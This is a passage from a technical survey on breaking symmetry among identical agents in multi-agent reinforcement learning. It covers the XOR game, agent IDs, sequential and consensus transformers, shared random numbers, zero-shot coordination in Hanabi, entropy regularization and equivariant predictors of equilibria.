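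In a longer task, random sampling is often enough to make identical agents act differently. Two agents that sample their moves will sooner or later choose different ones, and from then on their observations differ. With two equally likely moves this takes two attempts on average, so the delay is short, which matters little unless the first move decides everything. Agents that act greedily after training keep choosing the same move until the environment makes their observations differ.

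Building more symmetries into a network can create more ties. Suppose robots at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) must cover landmarks at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A network with only permutation symmetry can send the left robot up and the right one down, because the landmarks are to the right of one robot and to the left of the other. If the network is also symmetric under left-right reflection, the robots are mirror images and must choose the upper landmark with the same probability, so they cover both landmarks at most half the time. Symmetry under a half-turn doesn't cause this problem, because a half-turn swaps the landmarks as well as the robots.

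The remaining conditions do not hold in many practical systems. Agent IDs make the joint policy depend on the numbering, communication can make the agents' choices depend on one another, and many tasks reward identical actions, such as firing at the same enemy. Designers who face the problem can add IDs, let the agents act in sequence or give them shared random numbers.

### Agent IDs and generated policies

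A shared network can learn that agent 1 takes action 0 and agent 2 takes action 1 if its input includes the agent's ID. The network can still be symmetric in the entities that each agent observes, as HPN is, but it needs more data than a network that treats the agents alike.

IDs make a solution possible, but the learning algorithm may still fail to find it. VDN adds the agents' values together, and no such sum can match the XOR rewards. The sums for the two losing action pairs, Q₁(0) + Q₂(0) and Q₁(1) + Q₂(1), should both be 0, and the sums for the two winning pairs, Q₁(0) + Q₂(1) and Q₁(1) + Q₂(0), should both be 1. But the two losing sums add up to the same total as the two winning sums, so the totals cannot be 0 and 2. If the team explores all four pairs equally often, the best fit is 0.5 for each pair, so the learned values do not favor any action.

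QMIX cannot match all four rewards either, but it can represent a winning choice. It can give the correct values for (0, 1) and both losing pairs if it underestimates the other winning pair, (1, 0).

The offset that an ID adds to the first hidden layer cannot by itself reverse how an agent responds to an observation. Suppose the observation x is either −1 or 1, and agent 1 should turn right when x is 1 while agent 2 should turn right when x is −1. A single layer computes the score wx + vᵢ for turning right, and no offsets v₁ and v₂ can reverse the effect of x for only one agent. *HyperMARL* generates separate weights for each agent, so it can use w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. An ordinary network with a hidden layer can learn the same behavior, but it has to combine several units to make the effect of the observation depend on the ID.

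Both designs need a numbering of the agents agreed in advance. A company that runs its own warehouse robots can use their serial numbers. But each role belongs to a particular agent, so a robot added to the team has no learned role until training includes its number.

### Acting in sequence

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), introduced in 2022, generates the agents' actions one after another. An attention encoder processes all the agents' observations, and a decoder then computes each agent's action probabilities based on the encoder's output and the actions already chosen. In the XOR game, the first agent can pick either action and the second picks the other. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over actions is a product of such conditional probabilities, so MAT can in principle represent any joint policy.

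Patil and colleagues found that MAT won every XOR game with two players and every game with three. They object that it needs one round of computation per agent and a fixed order. If identical robots have to agree among themselves on who goes first, they face another XOR game. A central computer that controls the whole team avoids this ordering problem because it can choose any order.

The order also affects what MAT learns. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which both agents receive the reward shown below.

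| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −100 | 100 |

If agent 1 moves first while agent 2 still responds at random, agent 1 averages 0.5 from A and 0 from B, so training pushes it toward A, and the team can end up with a reward of 1. If agent 2 moves first instead, it averages −49.5 from A and 50 from B, which leads the team toward the best outcome. Later methods also learn the order, but Zhao and colleagues point out that n agents have n! possible orders, or 40,320 for eight agents.

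### A consensus without an order

Zhao and colleagues propose the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), which keeps MAT's central view of all observations but removes the order of action.

1. An attention encoder without position embeddings turns the observations into one vector per agent.
2. A weighted average, followed by a small network, compresses these vectors into one. A decoder refines the result over several rounds, by default one per agent, and a second compression combines all the versions into a consensus vector c.
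3. An output network computes each agent's action probabilities from that agent's own vector and c, and all agents act at once.

Zhao and colleagues do not report an XOR test, but CMAT's design implies that it cannot pass one. Players with identical observations have identical vectors and receive the same c, so their action probabilities are equal and they win at most half the time. If the observations include an agent ID, the vectors differ and CMAT can pass.

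Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given set of observations, CMAT's agents choose their actions independently, whereas MAT's agents can correlate theirs. Independent agents can still win the XOR game if agent 1 always plays 0 and agent 2 always plays 1. CMAT fails because its agents choose independently and its output network cannot distinguish them.

As future work, they suggest drawing c at random. This would allow correlated actions, but it would not solve the XOR game for identical agents that share an output network. Both agents would receive the same c and therefore have the same action probabilities, so the limit of one half would apply for every value of c. A random signal helps identical agents take different roles only if each agent receives a different number.

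In benchmarks based on StarCraft, simulated robot bodies and football, CMAT did better than MAT and other baselines in most scenarios. After a further stage of fine-tuning, it came first in every scenario, over five training runs each. The agents in these tasks mostly differ in position or control different joints, so the results are evidence that the consensus vector helps coordination in general, but they don't show that it can break exact ties.

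### Shared random numbers

Patil and colleagues solve the problem with an attention network called Diamond Attention. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. In its attention layers, each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers but can attend to every task, such as a landmark or an enemy. The agent with the highest number therefore chooses without considering any teammate, while the agent with the lowest number considers all of them.

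In the XOR game, the player with the higher number can always play 0 and the other 1. The network is still equivariant, because swapping the players together with their numbers swaps their actions. But the players are no longer exchangeable, since their numbers differ. The symmetry holds on average, as it does with random noise in a graph network.

The players must broadcast their numbers, because otherwise their two choices would again be independent samples from the same distribution. Patil and colleagues tested a version that replaces the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Like the ordinary methods, it won no XOR games when acting greedily and half of them when sampling.

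The use of randomness has a precedent in distributed computing. Patil and colleagues cite Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without identifiers cannot break symmetry by a deterministic procedure. They also calculate how many random bits the players need. If each of n players broadcasts k random bits, all the strings differ with probability

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ).

For five players with 8 bits each, this is 0.96. Patil and colleagues count every repeated string as a loss, which is slightly too pessimistic because players with equal strings can still sample different actions. This does not matter for Diamond Attention because two real numbers drawn at random are almost never equal.

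The table shows success rates for greedy actions before the slash and sampled actions after it. In the last column, the network was trained with two players and three actions, then played with three players.

| Method | Two players, two actions | Three players, three actions | Trained with two players, tested with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, QMIX and four others | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
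| MAT | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Diamond Attention without its mask | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

Diamond Attention wins every game with two players, the number it trained on, but none when a third player is added, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because two players need only two of the three actions, so the third player repeats one of those two actions.

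Training also fails in larger games. With five players it did not converge, even when Patil and colleagues shaped the reward to give partial credit. (Elsewhere they give the limit as more than five.) They attribute the failure mainly to rare rewards, since random play succeeds only 3.8% of the time with five players, but say the architecture may also contribute.

The StarCraft results come from SMACLite, a lightweight reimplementation of SMAC. Patil and colleagues trained on 2s3z, where each side has two stalkers and three zealots, and tested the same weights on 3s5z, where each side has three stalkers and five zealots.

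| Network | Win rate on 2s3z (training) | Win rate on 3s5z (no further training) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without the mask | 100% | 0% |
| With dropout instead of the mask | 100% | 0% |
| MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX and MAT | 100% | Cannot run |

Patil and colleagues conclude that the coordination transfers because of the random ranking. The mask may also help because it hides a different number of teammates from each agent at every step, so the network trains on groups of many sizes. Without the mask, the network usually sees the whole team. An experiment that hid random teammates without ranking the agents would separate the two explanations. The published table gives no spread across training runs, and the comparison omits networks such as UPDeT that can also run on a larger team.

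Despite this gain, the win rate on the training map fell from 100% to 83.2%. Patil and colleagues had to replace the last attention block with a simpler output layer to accept a new number of enemies, but the versions without the mask also use that layer and still won every battle, so the loss seems to come from the mask. The method also requires a broadcast at every step, which purely decentralized agents cannot make.

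### Coordinating with a stranger

So far, symmetry has prevented teammates from settling on a useful arbitrary choice, such as who goes first. Arbitrary choices become a problem when agents have to work with a partner they have never met. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ten levers, nine marked 1 and one marked 0.9. Two players each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they earn the amount on it, and otherwise they earn nothing.

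Players who train together can agree on any lever marked 1 and earn 1 every time. A stranger who trained separately has probably picked another of the nine, so two such players match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. An equivariant policy cannot prefer one of the nine identical levers to another. If it gives them a total probability of q, and both players use it, the expected payoff is

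q²/9 + 0.9(1 − q)².

This function is convex in q, so its maximum is at an endpoint. It equals 0.9 at q = 0 and 0.11 at q = 1, so the best symmetric policy always pulls the 0.9 lever. Symmetry lowers the payoff by 0.1 with a familiar partner and raises it by 0.79 with a stranger.

Here the symmetry is in the labels of the actions, not the numbering of the agents. Researchers measure its effect by comparing self-play, the score of agents that trained together, with cross-play, the score of agents paired from separate training runs. The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about color and rank. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. The five colors are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel the game. One team may learn that a hint about red means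 "play this card", while another uses blue for the same message.

Muglich and colleagues make a recurrent network equivariant by averaging its outputs and, at each step, its memory over relabellings of the colors. They use 5 or 10 of the 120 relabellings, chosen so that combining any two gives another in the set, which the proof of equivariance requires. Their baseline is other-play, a 2020 method that relabels the game at random for each partner during training. With 10 relabellings, the equivariant agents scored 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for other-play. The difference is about as large as the combined standard error, but the equivariant agents also scored 0 in fewer games, 19.7% compared with 30.8%.

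The averaging also works on networks that are already trained. It raised the cross-play score of independent Q-learners from 10.53 to 13.62 and that of other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. Other-play had already trained its agents on all 120 relabellings, so the second gain suggests that this training had not made them fully equivariant. Both scores remain far below the roughly 24 points that each of these teams earns in self-play, because color accounts for only some of the conventions that differ between teams.

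### Entropy and learned symmetries

Symmetric behavior can also emerge without a symmetric network. The entropy bonus is a standard training term that rewards an agent for spreading its probability over many actions. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any Dec-POMDP, a large enough weight α on this bonus leads training to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy is equivariant under all the task's symmetries. The proof covers policies stored as tables and trained with exact gradients in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy training steps, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error.

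The Hanabi experiments used independent PPO with recurrent networks, and the agents took their most probable actions after training. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score only from 24.51 to 24.48. With three players, cross-play rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

The XOR game shows the cost of the same mechanism. Exchanging the two actions for both players leaves the game unchanged, so an equivariant policy must give each action a probability of one half, even if the players have IDs or separate networks. If they choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, the training objective is

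p + q − 2pq + α(H(p) + H(q)),

where H is the entropy of each player's choice. This function is strictly concave once α exceeds 0.5, and its only maximum is then p = q = 1/2. A bonus strong enough to make strangers compatible thus removes the division of roles that the IDs made possible, and the team wins only half its games.

Forkel and colleagues also found games in which a strong bonus leads to the wrong symmetric policy. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send Bob a signal, show him the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. The team gains 10 if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. If the penalty is 8, the best symmetric policy earns 2. With a high α, Bob guesses wrong too often for showing the animal to be worth the penalty, so Alice learns to end the game for 1. In the card game Yokai, cross-play matched self-play only when α was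 so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the set of symmetries to include transformations of observations and actions that turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy, even if they change the rules of the game. In one example, two matching choices lead through different states to the same total reward, so exchanging them is a symmetry of the returns but not of the dynamics. Each agent learns such transformations from its own trained policies and uses them in other-play.

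The table compares the Hanabi results for two players. The studies trained their agents differently, so the fair comparisons are within each study.

| Study | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues, 2022 | Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | Equivariant, 10 relabellings | 23.95 | 16.08 |
| Muglich and colleagues, 2025 | Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| | Other-play, 120 color relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
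| | Other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues, 2025 | Independent PPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | Independent PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Eleven learned transformations did far better than all 120 color relabellings, which supports the view that color is only part of the problem. Learned transformations worked less well in OvercookedV2, a cooperative cooking game, where the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at playing with their own training partners.

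### When every option looks the same

The lever game has a good symmetric solution because one lever's reward differs from the rest. If all the levers give the same reward, an equivariant policy has to choose at random, and it matches a stranger's choice no more often than an arbitrary convention would. To do better, the partners need something to happen during the game that distinguishes one lever from the others.

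A second round can be enough for identical players to coordinate. In a game that Muglich and colleagues (2025) describe, two players choose among three identical levers twice and see each other's first choice. Each first picks a lever at random. If they match, which happens a third of the time, they repeat the choice. If not, they both switch to the lever that neither has used, so the second round always succeeds. The expected number of matches is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. With only two levers, this plan doesn't work because a mismatch leaves no unused lever.

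*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a signal through attention. In its card game, two players must privately choose the same one of five cards after seven preparatory steps, and each sees the cards in its own random order and colors. Without a signal, they match with probability 1/5. The paper's method, MATE, shows each player where its partner's network was attending one step earlier and trains both to focus on relevant objects. It achieved the highest cross-play scores on this game, a foraging task and OvercookedV2. The players coordinate using information from the current episode, so they do not need a convention from training, but they do need access to each other's attention while they act.

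### Symmetric predictions of equilibria

Duan and colleagues' generalization result favors equivariant predictors, but they also prove that equivariance can lower the reward. Their networks take a game's payoff table as input and predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A predictor built to ignore how the actions are numbered cannot predict some equilibria.

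The simplest case is a game in which two players earn 1 each for choosing the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but swapping the two actions for both players leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an equivariant network cannot favor either pair. It can predict only that both players choose at random, which earns them 1/2 each on average instead of 1.

The loss can be much larger. In the next game, each cell lists the payoffs of player 1 and player 2, and ε is a small positive number.

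| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, ½ + ε |
| Player 1: action 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, ½ + ε |
| Player 1: action 3 | ½ + ε, 0 | ½ + ε, 0 | ε, ε |

The best equilibria give the two players a total reward of 2. A symmetric predictor has to give actions 1 and 2 equal probability. If both players mix the two equally, each gets ½, but a player who switched to action 3 would get ½ + ε, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium the predictor can output is the one where both play action 3, which gives them 2ε in total. As ε shrinks, the predictor loses almost all of the possible reward.

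The loss disappears for correlated equilibria, in which the players may follow recommendations from a common random source. Duan and colleagues prove that equivariant predictors of correlated equilibria can achieve as high a total payoff as unrestricted ones. In both games, the source can recommend action 1 to both players half the time and action 2 to both otherwise, which treats the actions equally and always earns the full payoff of 2. A common signal is enough here because the players want to match. In the XOR game, identical players would also need the source to send them different recommendations.
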